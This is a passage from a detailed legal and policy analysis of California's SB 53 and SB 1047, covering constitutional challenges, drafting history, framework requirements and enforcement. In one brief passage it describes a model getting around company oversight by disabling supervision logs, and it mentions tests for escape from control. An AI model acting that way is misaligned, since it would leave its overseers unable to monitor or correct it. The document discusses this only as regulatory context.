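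California would also have trouble producing evidence. In the climate case, it could cite studies showing that companies which reported their emissions reduced them. Nobody can yet measure whether publishing a framework makes a catastrophe less likely, because no such catastrophe has happened. To argue that it was preventing deception, California would need examples of developers making misleading claims about safety. The climate panel rejected that justification because the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

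If a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 53, it would ask whether California could have reduced the risk while interfering less with speech. In the climate case, one of the court's answers was that the state could regulate emissions directly. For AI, the equivalent would be to regulate what developers do, as SB 1047 would have done by banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Taking the speech objection to SB 53 seriously therefore strengthens the case for SB 1047's rules of conduct.

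The framework requirement will probably survive unless the Ninth Circuit sharply narrows the category of commercial speech. The published risk assessment is more vulnerable, but a company can comply largely by reporting tests and results, which was not possible under SB 261. Both requirements seem somewhat safer than the assessment of possible harm in SB 1047's statement of compliance, but no safer than the purely factual parts of that statement.

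### Has anyone challenged SB 53?

No one appears to have sued over SB 53 by early December 2026. In June, Sokhansanj and Arnold discussed it as a law that a ruling on AB 2013 might affect, rather than one already in court. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws that a broad victory for xAI could endanger.

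A developer that wanted to sue could probably follow xAI's example by publishing a minimal framework and asking California to promise not to enforce the law. Getting a preliminary injunction would be harder. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a judge refused xAI one against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, largely because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. That decision does not bind California courts, but a developer seeking a preliminary injunction against SB 53 would have to explain why it had waited more than eleven months after the law took effect.

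## Why California changed the design

SB 53 is somewhat easier to defend in court than SB 1047, but that does not show that California adopted it for that reason. The people who amended, vetoed and replaced SB 1047 gave reasons at each step and hardly mentioned the Constitution. They mostly argued that nobody knew enough to set safety standards, that the bill would hurt California's AI industry, or that Congress should act instead.

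### The amendments and letters of 2024

Calvin gave reasons for most of the August 2024 amendments. By Calvin's account, they added limits on civil penalties because critics worried about premature enforcement, and removed the Frontier Model Division because of complaints about overhead. They also dropped a rule requiring uniform prices after start-ups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. Calvin's legal reasons concerned ordinary state law. For example, the new wording on injunctions matched the test that California courts already used. Calvin did not mention free speech or due process.

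Several of these changes responded to Anthropic, which had written to Wiener in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if he amended it. The company objected to letting the state sue over the quality of a safety protocol before anything had gone wrong. It argued that this approach might work in a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still being researched. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

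Anthropic proposed allowing enforcement before any harm occurred in only three situations: a company failed to write, publish or follow a safety protocol; it lied about the protocol; or there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. The company would choose what went into the protocol. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company was liable.

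The first half of this proposal is close to what SB 53 became a year later. In August 2024, Wiener accepted only part of the proposal and kept the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and the state's power to seek an injunction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company was not certain.

OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill in his letter. The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar argument for federal regulation in April (CalChamber, 2024). Eight of California's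 Democratic members of Congress also urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi publicly opposed it.

### The veto

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model.

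Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". But he wanted the law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and how fast they were improving. He raised no constitutional objection. Two weeks earlier, at a technology conference, he had expressed worry about the bill's "chilling effect", but he was talking about open-source developers and the state's competitiveness, not using the phrase in its common legal sense of deterring speech.

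Foley & Lardner also summarised the veto as a disagreement about which models the bill covered. But Newsom later signed SB 53, which suggests that coverage was not the decisive problem. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold, takes no account of where a model is used, and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenues. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce pointed this out in 2025, quoting his veto message against the new bill before he signed it.

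Newsom can reasonably be defended as consistent, because a crude threshold does less damage when the law's requirements are light. A company with a harmless model loses little by publishing a document about it. But on that view, the most important issue was how much the law demanded of companies.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They published their final report in June 2025 without endorsing any particular bill.

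The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing that July, gives the legislature's fullest account of the report. The committee began with what researchers call the evidence dilemma. A state that regulates early may require measures that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for proof of danger, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

The working group proposed an approach it called "trust but verify", which would require companies to disclose what they know and let outsiders check it. It compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it. AI developers similarly know more about their models than anyone else, so policymakers cannot judge the risks without the developers' test results. The group also recommended that developers report dangerous incidents to the government, much as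 hospitals report medical complications, and that the law protect employees who report violations of a company's own safety policy.

The working group thought disclosure alone was not enough. It wrote that developers were "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology" and called third-party risk assessment "essential". It conceded that few qualified evaluators existed and that they had no agreed standards.

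This is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into a statute, but a weaker one against SB 1047's final text, which required reasonable care and let developers choose their tests. That standard could have become stricter as the science improved. SB 1047 would also have produced much of the evidence the working group wanted, because it required developers to publish protocols and audit reports. The evidence dilemma therefore explains SB 53's reporting duties better than it explains why the bill dropped SB 1047's standard of care.

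### SB 53 in the summer of 2025

Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill three weeks after the working group reported. In a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), he said the amendments built on the group's recommendations and would "support trust, fairness, and accountability". The release also described the bill as turning companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and creating a level playing field. Without such a law, a company that keeps its promises may lose business to one that quietly drops them.

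The bill's sponsors made the same case at the July hearing. Secure AI Project and its allies linked SB 53's provisions to four of the working group's recommendations, and stressed that the bill required companies to be open about their methods but did not dictate which methods to use. They also said it would require little beyond what the companies were already doing.

At that stage the privacy committee wanted a stronger bill. It added a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030, comparing self-assessment by companies to letting students grade their own exams. It also limited the bill to companies with revenues above $100 million, noting that Anthropic had recently proposed a transparency law with the same threshold.

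By September, Wiener had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. The committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists these and about ten other changes as made "to address opposition concerns". The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors lost the bill's whistleblower protections. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) likewise attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

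Anthropic supported SB 53, telling the committee that the bill used disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The main trade associations still wanted more changes, including a 60-day period to correct a violation before the state could impose a penalty.

The reasons given over the two years fall into three groups:

| Who and when | Too little evidence | Economic cost | Politics |
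|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2024 | Best practices are still a research question | Rigid rules could hold back useful work | |
| Calvin, August 2024 | Nobody can foresee every harm or plan every test | A new agency and price lists are a burden | Critics fear early enforcement |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | | Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave | Congress should act |
| Newsom, September 2024 | The bill lacks an empirical basis | It could curtail innovation | |
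| Working group, June 2025 | Disclosure would supply missing evidence | Openness rewards careful companies | |
| Wiener, July 2025 | The bill follows the working group | It levels the playing field | Companies have already made these promises |
| September 2025 amendments | | Lower penalties and fewer duties | Opponents had objected |

### How close anyone came to a constitutional argument

In April 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee called part of SB 1047 "arguably overly vague". It said that the bill used reasonableness in so many definitions and standards that people might struggle to interpret it. The committee wanted "concrete benchmarks and standards", partly to give developers clear direction, which resembles the constitutional requirement of fair notice. But it also wanted to help prosecutors hold developers to the rules, whereas the vagueness doctrine exists to restrain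 prosecutors. The committee was giving drafting advice, and Wiener promised to keep working on the wording.

When the Assembly privacy committee took up SB 1047 in June 2024, it answered a different complaint, about the bill's burden. It insisted that the requirements were "not onerous" and that basic risk assessments were the least Californians should expect. The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill two weeks later. In another argument about evidence, the Judiciary Committee's staff stressed the uncertainty around AI and the unpredictable behaviour of advanced models, according to California Insider.

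In July 2025, Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53, told the privacy committee that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators", and could punish responsible developers. A lawyer could easily have turned the complaint about vagueness into a due-process claim. The group's objection to the bill's "forced transparency" was practical rather than legal. It argued that published reports would help competitors and attackers. Trade associations similarly compared the disclosures to a bank publishing the location of its security cameras.

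The July text included one constitutional finding, which concerned public access to government records rather than the rights of developers. California's constitution gives the public a right to see those records, so the legislature had to justify keeping incident reports secret. In the September analysis, neither the committee nor the opponents it quoted mentioned the First Amendment or due process.

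Outside the legislature, at least one critic, an AEI commentator, wrote in 2024 of "First Amendment problems with all AI regulation". The commentator complained that in about a dozen conversations only one person had known of these problems, and that person had read the commentator's work.

The public record cannot rule out that constitutional concerns influenced the design privately. Legislators can get confidential legal advice, and a bill's author has good reason not to publicize doubts that a challenger could later quote in court. Opponents had no such reason to keep quiet, and a credible warning that SB 53 was unconstitutional would have helped them, but in their letters they wrote about costs, security and definitions instead.

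### Did the courts, the veto or the evidence shape SB 53?

Fear of the courts also makes it hard to explain what Wiener cut from SB 1047. He largely removed its rules of conduct and kept its disclosure requirements, although a lawyer worried mainly about compelled speech would have advised him to keep the rules and trim the disclosures.

Concern about vagueness would explain the change better, since SB 53 dropped the reasonable care standard. But that standard was the least vulnerable to this objection of those in SB 1047, and legislators had already removed the most vulnerable provision, certification under penalty of perjury, in August 2024.

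One change made after July 2025 looks like a response to the compelled-speech cases. The July amendments would have required developers to publish their reasoning for releasing each new model, which comes close to compelled opinion. The final law dropped that requirement. Another change moved assessments of internal use from company websites to confidential filings with the Office of Emergency Services, but that confidentiality would have helped little in court after the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling in *NetChoice*. The lower penalties, the higher revenue threshold and the removal of the audits saved companies money or reduced their legal exposure, and had little to do with speech.

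Akerman, a law firm, has since written that a similar law, Illinois' SB 315, was designed to avoid "constitutional and political landmines", and that its drafters seemed to have had First Amendment scrutiny in mind. Akerman inferred this from the text, which requires companies to describe their own policies and defines catastrophic risk narrowly. SB 53 shares both features, but they are weak evidence that its drafters were also thinking about the First Amendment, because the law would look much the same if they had only wanted to satisfy the governor and a few large companies.

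The Illinois bill also requires yearly independent audits. If Akerman is right that its drafters were trying to avoid a lawsuit, they evidently thought audits were compatible with that aim. Concern about a constitutional challenge is therefore a poor explanation for why California dropped audits.

The working group's argument about evidence explains the change better, because it accounts for the timing of the July rewrite and for most of what SB 53 requires companies to report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, also explains SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. The report is well informed but not neutral, because Cuéllar co-wrote it and has since joined Anthropic.

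However, the evidence argument cannot explain the September cuts. Wiener removed the audits even though the working group had called outside assessment essential. He also raised the revenue threshold fivefold, although the group had cautioned against basing coverage on company size because small firms can build risky models.

The veto and pressure from industry explain more of the change than anything else. The veto showed that Newsom would not sign a bill as demanding as SB 1047. With it, Newsom created the working group whose report gave Wiener a design that Newsom could hardly disown. Anthropic had proposed the core of that design in 2024, partly because it thought the science was too immature for anything stricter. The political and evidential explanations therefore overlap, and the record does not show how much the evidence persuaded Newsom and how much the companies did. There is much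 less evidence that either he or Wiener was trying to satisfy the courts.

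## What SB 53 requires a framework to say

As amended in September 2025, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a document covering ten subjects but lets them decide most of its content. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must apply to the developer's frontier models, and the developer must post it where it is easy to find on its website.

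### The ten subjects

A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches each of these:

1. Standards: building national and international standards, and practices the industry agrees on, into the framework.
2. Risk thresholds: deciding when a model is capable enough that it could pose a catastrophic risk. The company may use several tiers.
3. Mitigations: applying safeguards that fit what those assessments found.
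4. Deployment decisions: checking the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house.
5. Outside assessors: using third parties to assess the risks and to judge whether the safeguards work.
6. Updates: revising the framework, including what triggers a revision and how much a model must change before it needs a new public report.
7. Security of model weights: keeping outsiders and its own staff from altering or taking weights it has not released.
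8. Incident response: identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them.
9. Governance: making sure, through its internal organisation, that it carries out these processes.
10. Internal use: assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The last subject covers dangers that involve no customer. For example, a model that writes and runs code on the company's own servers might switch off the logging that engineers use to supervise it. The seventh subject presumably covers models that customers use over the internet but cannot download, since the company has released the service but not the weights.

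None of the ten items mentions versions of a model that other people have modified, which a protocol under SB 1047 had to address. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked for an explicit statement that a developer is not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially changed. The law does not include one, so it leaves open how far a framework must consider what happens after someone else retrains the model.

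### What "approaches" requires

The law requires the company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, but the framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" the ten subjects.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches using third parties, but it sets no minimum for their involvement. One developer could give outside testers a month with every new model and delay the release if they find something alarming, while another could invite a single consultant for a day each year and treat the findings as advice. Both could meet this requirement by describing what they do. The law also doesn't limit how high a company can set its risk thresholds, so it may choose one that no model is likely to reach.

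The Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that it asked developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that saying they don't can be an acceptable answer. At the hearing that month (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025), Wiener described the aim as transparency, "to just ensure that they have protocols in place".

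Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* concluded that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It scored the law against ten principles of its own and found no more than partial alignment with any of them. The gaps include missing requirements for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and for the ability to shut a model down. The law also requires a description of cybersecurity without specifying which attackers the security should withstand.

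Those gaps are real, though one of the two zeros was for data stewardship, including intellectual property rights in training data, which SB 53 was never meant to cover. "Intentions" is also too weak a word for promises a company has to keep. But the criticism is fair about the earlier step, when the company decides what to promise.

### Changing a framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a company that reviews its framework and finds nothing to change has complied. A developer that makes a material modification must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, and no official has to approve the change.

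The revision rule appears to let a company weaken a promise shortly before keeping it would become inconvenient. Suppose a framework calls for four weeks of outside testing before each release. A rival is about to launch a stronger model, so on Monday the company cuts the period to one week. It releases its own model the following Monday and publishes the new framework two weeks later, citing competition as the reason for the change. The public would learn about the change only once the model was in use, although the company would have to avoid misleading anyone in the meantime by pointing to the old version.

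A stricter rule that barred companies from lowering their commitments would have given them a strong reason to commit to very little in the first place, and would have made it hard to drop a test that had turned out to be useless. The legislature could have avoided both problems by requiring a company to publish a change before acting on it.

### The report with each new model

A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving outside testers access does not require a report.

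Frontier developers of any size must give seven pieces of information:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use.

When a large frontier developer reports on a model's release, it must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which it involved outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework for that model. Readers can then compare the framework's general promises with what the developer reports doing for that release. If the framework promises outside testing and the report mentions no outside evaluators, either the developer didn't follow its framework or the report is incomplete.

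However, a summary can be as short as "We tested the model for biological risk and found it below our threshold" or as long as a ten-page account with the scores and the test design. A developer may put the information in its system card or model card, which companies already publish with new models. The Assembly privacy committee complained that these cards vary widely in detail and can create a false impression that some models are safer than others. SB 53 does little about that, since it encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in their reports.

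### Redactions

A developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

There is a strong case for allowing redactions, because a framework that explained exactly which requests a model's filters fail to catch would help the people the filters are meant to stop. The governor's working group similarly distinguished general details about risks, which companies can usually publish safely, from specific vulnerabilities, which need more care. The trade associations thought the law should go further and exempt confidential information from disclosure, so companies would not have to justify each redaction.

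Nobody checks a developer's redactions in advance. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of a developer's documents. SB 53 has no such clause, so an official who suspects that a company has hidden an embarrassing result as a "trade secret" would have to get the original through an ordinary investigation or lawsuit. The original should still exist because of the five-year retention rule.

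### Summaries of internal-use risk

Companies often use a new model for weeks or months before they release it, and they may never release some models. The transparency report does not cover this period. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their own use of their models and send the summary to the Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. The office's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal that accepts both these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents.

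The word "any" weakens this requirement. A company has to summarise any assessment it has made of the risk of its internal models, so one that has made none can argue that it has nothing to send. The best answer to that argument is in the framework, whose tenth subject is how the company assesses internal-use risk. A company that described regular assessments there would break its own framework by skipping them.

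The office may show the summaries only to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. From 2027, the office must publish yearly statistics on critical safety incidents, but this duty does not cover the summaries. The clause that lets the state pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature does not mention the summaries. The trade associations still objected that quarterly reports were unnecessary and that a collection of them would attract criminals and foreign governments.

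The committee's reason for the rule was that the most serious risks may emerge well before a company releases a model. If that is right, this secrecy gives the public the least information about the period that matters most. But a company can write more candidly for a few officials than it could if its competitors were also reading.

### How the text grew and then loosened

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a statement of intent, and its spring versions did not require companies to publish anything about safety. According to the drafts collected by CalMatters and the dates in LegiScan, the 8 July text required large developers to write, implement and publish a "safety and security protocol" that described nine subjects "in specific detail". The 17 July text added a requirement to "comply with" the protocol. It also made thresholds a separate subject and required developers to explain whether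 they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they controlled.

The version of 2 September kept this list. Three days later Wiener replaced it, and with it the phrase "in specific detail".

| Matter | Text of 17 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | "In specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each subject |
| Testing | The procedures used to test for misuse, malfunction and escape from control | Defining and assessing thresholds |
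| Reaching a threshold | The actions the developer will take at each one | Applying mitigations based on the assessments |
| Repeating the tests | How far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | Nothing |
| Responding to an incident | Whom the developer will notify, how quickly, and whether it can shut the model down | Identifying and responding to incidents |
| Standards and governance | Nothing | Both are required subjects |
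| Regular review | Nothing | At least once a year |

The September rewrite added some useful requirements, including a yearly review and coverage of internal governance. But on almost every matter that both versions cover, it replaced a requirement to state a fact with a requirement to describe an approach. A reader of a protocol written under the July text could have looked up what the company would do when a model crossed a threshold.

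The same rewrite removed detail from the reports on new models. The July version would have required a large developer to disclose how long outside evaluators had with the model, whether they were independent, and any limits it had placed on what they could publish. The developer would also have had to announce whether the model had reached a threshold and, the first time that happened, report it to the Attorney General as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt. For outside evaluators, the final law requires developers to disclose only the "extent" of their involvement, and reaching a threshold no longer counts as an incident.

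At the September hearing, Wiener told the committee that the disclosures had been "streamlined and simplified". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, testified that the last round of amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and others. In their letter, the trade associations welcomed the change in the level of detail but still called the bill's requirements "highly detailed".

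### Can a framework say almost nothing?

Would a framework comply with SB 53 if it gave each of the ten subjects a single vague sentence, such as "We take cybersecurity seriously and apply appropriate protections"? Would it comply if the company wrote clearly but refused to do something, as in "We do not use third parties to assess catastrophic risk"?

The first company would rely on the drafting history. The legislature considered a bill that demanded specific detail, then removed that phrase, and courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that the law does not require what the missing words required. The committee's remark that the bill prescribes no particular standards supports the same reading.

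The Attorney General would have several arguments that a framework of ten platitudes does not comply. A framework has to consist of "protocols", and a declaration that the company takes security seriously is not a protocol. The law also requires the company to describe *how* it approaches a subject, and such a declaration does not explain how the company protects its weights. The legislature found that some developers' reporting was not "consistent and sufficient" and called for "standardized, and objective reporting", which would be pointless if platitudes were enough. The act directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. The penalty clause applies to a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", so publishing something under the right title is not necessarily enough.

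The Attorney General has the stronger argument, and a framework of ten empty sentences is probably unlawful. The deletion of "in specific detail" shows only that a framework can be general. A thirty-page framework that names committees, lists types of test and promises "appropriate" action throughout is a harder case. It loosely describes an approach, and a court that considered the deletion would probably accept it.

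The second company's refusal is more likely to be lawful, at least on outside assessment, because the company has stated its approach, which is to use none. A company could probably answer the same way about standards if it had adopted none.

Refusing would not work for some subjects. A company cannot lawfully write that it never revisits its framework, because the law requires a review every year. If it writes that it has no way of identifying critical safety incidents, it invites questions about how it will report them within 15 days, as the law also requires. If it has no process for ensuring that staff follow the framework, it will struggle to show that it has implemented one. And if it refused on thresholds, mitigations and internal use all at once, it would have no protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" risks, so its document would not meet the definition of a framework.

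Journalists, customers and rivals can also quote "We do not use third parties" against a company more easily than they can quote a vague sentence. The law therefore gives companies some reason to be vague, even though an honest statement is more useful to readers and easier to defend in court.

### What companies have published

According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major company to publish a framework under SB 53, on 19 December 2025. Its Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company evaluates and mitigates the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to an incident. These risks closely follow the law's definition of catastrophic risk. When it announced the framework, Anthropic praised the law for "preserving flexibility in how developers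 implement their safety measures".

xAI (2025) dated its first framework 30 December, two days before the law took effect. The opening paragraph describes the document as an outline of the company's "approach to policies for handling significant risks, including catastrophic risks". That is two steps away from a commitment, since it promises neither a way of handling the risks nor a policy, but an approach to policies. The framework adds that xAI "plans to continuously review and adjust" it, which sounds more demanding than the law's yearly review but sets no date.

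The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, six months later, opens in much the same way. It replaces "handling" risks with "mitigation of" them, and xAI now warns that it is difficult to anticipate every way the public might use its models. An outsider could not check any of these sentences against the company's conduct, but introductions are usually general, and the thresholds and safeguards matter far more.

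The voluntary policies that companies wrote before the law show how much thresholds can differ. In April 2025, OpenAI said a model would reach its threshold for high biological and chemical risk if it could give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. Someone has to decide how much help is meaningful. In August 2025, xAI instead used a number, aiming to release models only if they answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", or requests for dangerous information. This is easier to check but not necessarily stricter, because xAI chose the questions and a model that met the target could still do serious harm by answering one about a pathogen.

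## How a developer's own words become enforceable

xAI's numerical target was voluntary when the company set it in August 2025. Since January 2026, a large developer that puts a firm limit of this kind in its frontier AI framework has had a legal duty to keep to it. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about risk and compliance. Breaking either rule can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

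### The duty to comply

Under SB 53, a large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework. Suppose a company promises that outside biologists will test each new model for at least ten working days before release. It implements the promise by hiring the biologists and building the test into its release schedule, and it complies by having them test every model for the full ten days. The penalty clause refers only to a failure to comply. A company that had made no preparations but had not yet released a model would therefore be breaking the law without clearly risking a fine.

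The clause does not require the state to show that the company broke its promise deliberately or that anyone got hurt. Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that a company could pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error", according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the final Assembly vote. They wanted the state to pursue only material failures. The legislature did not add that limit, but it made the penalty depend on the severity of the violation, so a court should impose a much smaller penalty for a missing appendix than for a skipped test.

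### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bars all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they have followed their frameworks. The ban appears to cover blog posts, interviews and testimony to the legislature, because it is not limited to the documents the law requires.

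A developer can break its framework without making a false statement. If the company in the example publishes its framework in January intending to keep it, then releases a model in June after only six days of testing, it breaks the duty to comply. It makes a false statement only if it then claims that it followed the framework.

The ban does not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith, as long as it was also reasonable under the circumstances. If the safety director reports ten days of testing because the biologists' invoice listed ten, the mistake is honest, and relying on the invoice may well have been reasonable. The mistake would be much harder to excuse if the biologists had already emailed to complain about losing four days, even if the director had never opened the email.

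This exception covers statements only. It does not excuse the four missing days.

| | Breaking the framework | Misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Misleading statement about compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Does an honest, reasonable mistake excuse it? | No, but it may reduce the penalty | Yes | Yes |
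| Who risks the $1 million penalty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers only | Large frontier developers |

### What the state would have to prove

To win a penalty for a broken promise, the Attorney General would have to prove what the framework committed the company to do, that the commitment applied at the time, and that the company did not meet it. The usual civil standard is that each point must be more likely than not. The company could contest every point, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observed that what counts as a violation of a company's own framework "remains legally unclear".

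A developer accused of violating its framework might first argue that it never promised anything. "We will test every model for ten days" is plainly a commitment, while "we aim to test every model for ten days" probably obliges the company only to try. "We test every model for ten days" is harder to classify, because it describes a practice without mentioning the future. But SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach and then comply with the description, and that requirement would achieve little if only sentences containing "will" counted as commitments.

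SB 53's duty to comply probably does not cover a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. Anthropic, for example, has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy as well as the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53. A company is still prohibited from misleading people about whether it is keeping a voluntary promise.

The company and the state may also disagree about what a framework's words mean. Suppose the framework requires ten days of testing before "deployment", and after six days the company gives 200 customers a paid trial. The company would say that the trial was mainly an evaluation, which SB 53's definition of deployment excludes. A court could read the word as an ordinary member of the public would, or resolve the doubt against the company that wrote the framework, as contract law often does. The company would answer that courts should read penalties narrowly and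 that it had no warning of the state's interpretation. The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally concerns the act's wording and may not extend to a framework's.

The Attorney General also has to identify the version in force when the company acted. Companies revise these documents often. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) lists Anthropic's voluntary policy as version 3.4 in July 2026, and Meta's framework, under a new name, as version 2.1 that October. Because a company has 30 days to publish a change, the version on its website may be out of date. A company that relied on an unpublished change would need dated records to show that it had adopted the change before the release.

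Many commitments apply only once something has happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them "if-then commitments", and their exact wording can decide a case. Compare these two:

- "If our tests show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, we will restrict access to it."
- "We will restrict access to a model unless our tests rule out that it can help a novice make a pathogen."

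A company that skips the tests never triggers the first commitment, but the second still binds it. This stricter commitment is realistic, since the report describes several developers that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

Finally, the state needs evidence that the company fell short, and most of that evidence is inside the company. Outsiders can see when a model came out, but not how many days the biologists had with it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance" and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act, including a breach of the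 framework. The biologists in the example would know best how long the test lasted, but they would not have this protection if they were contractors.

### Counting violations

Suppose the company releases three models after six days of testing each, and claims each time that it followed its framework. It would be natural to count three broken commitments and three false statements, for a maximum penalty of $6 million. A court could also treat the episode as one failure, or count every day that each model stayed on sale. If each was on sale for 100 days, the penalties for the broken commitments alone could reach $300 million.

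SB 53 does not define a violation, and it lacks the clause, common in environmental law, that makes each day a separate violation. Under the state's consumer protection laws, California courts have decided how to count violations case by case. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, calculated at $1,250 per communication. Those laws allow at most $2,500 per violation, and a judge would probably count more cautiously under SB 53, where the maximum is 400 times as high.

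If a court counts only a few violations, the penalties are small for these companies. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

### Who can sue

Only the Attorney General can seek this penalty. The law firm Steptoe notes that the act lets private individuals sue only under its whistleblower provisions. However, SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws, including California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets public prosecutors, and people who have lost money or property, sue over business practices that break another law.

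The word "only" in SB 53 applies to its civil penalty, so a suit for an injunction might survive, though a company would argue that the legislature wanted the Attorney General alone to enforce the act. An injunction could matter more than a fine, because a judge could order the company to stop offering the model until the biologists had finished their ten days.

### How the FTC enforces privacy promises

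American regulators have held technology companies to their own published policies since the late 1990s. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC treats a privacy policy as a claim about the company's product. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning it could affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

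Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, ran an email service that reminded people to take their medicine. When it closed the service in 2001, an employee sent a notice that showed all 669 subscribers one another's email addresses. The company's privacy policy had said that it used security measures to protect confidentiality. The FTC alleged that this claim was deceptive because Lilly had not properly trained or supervised the employee. Lilly settled without a fine and agreed to set up a security programme. A fairly general promise and an unintended mistake were enough for the FTC to bring a case, so vague wording may not protect an AI developer.

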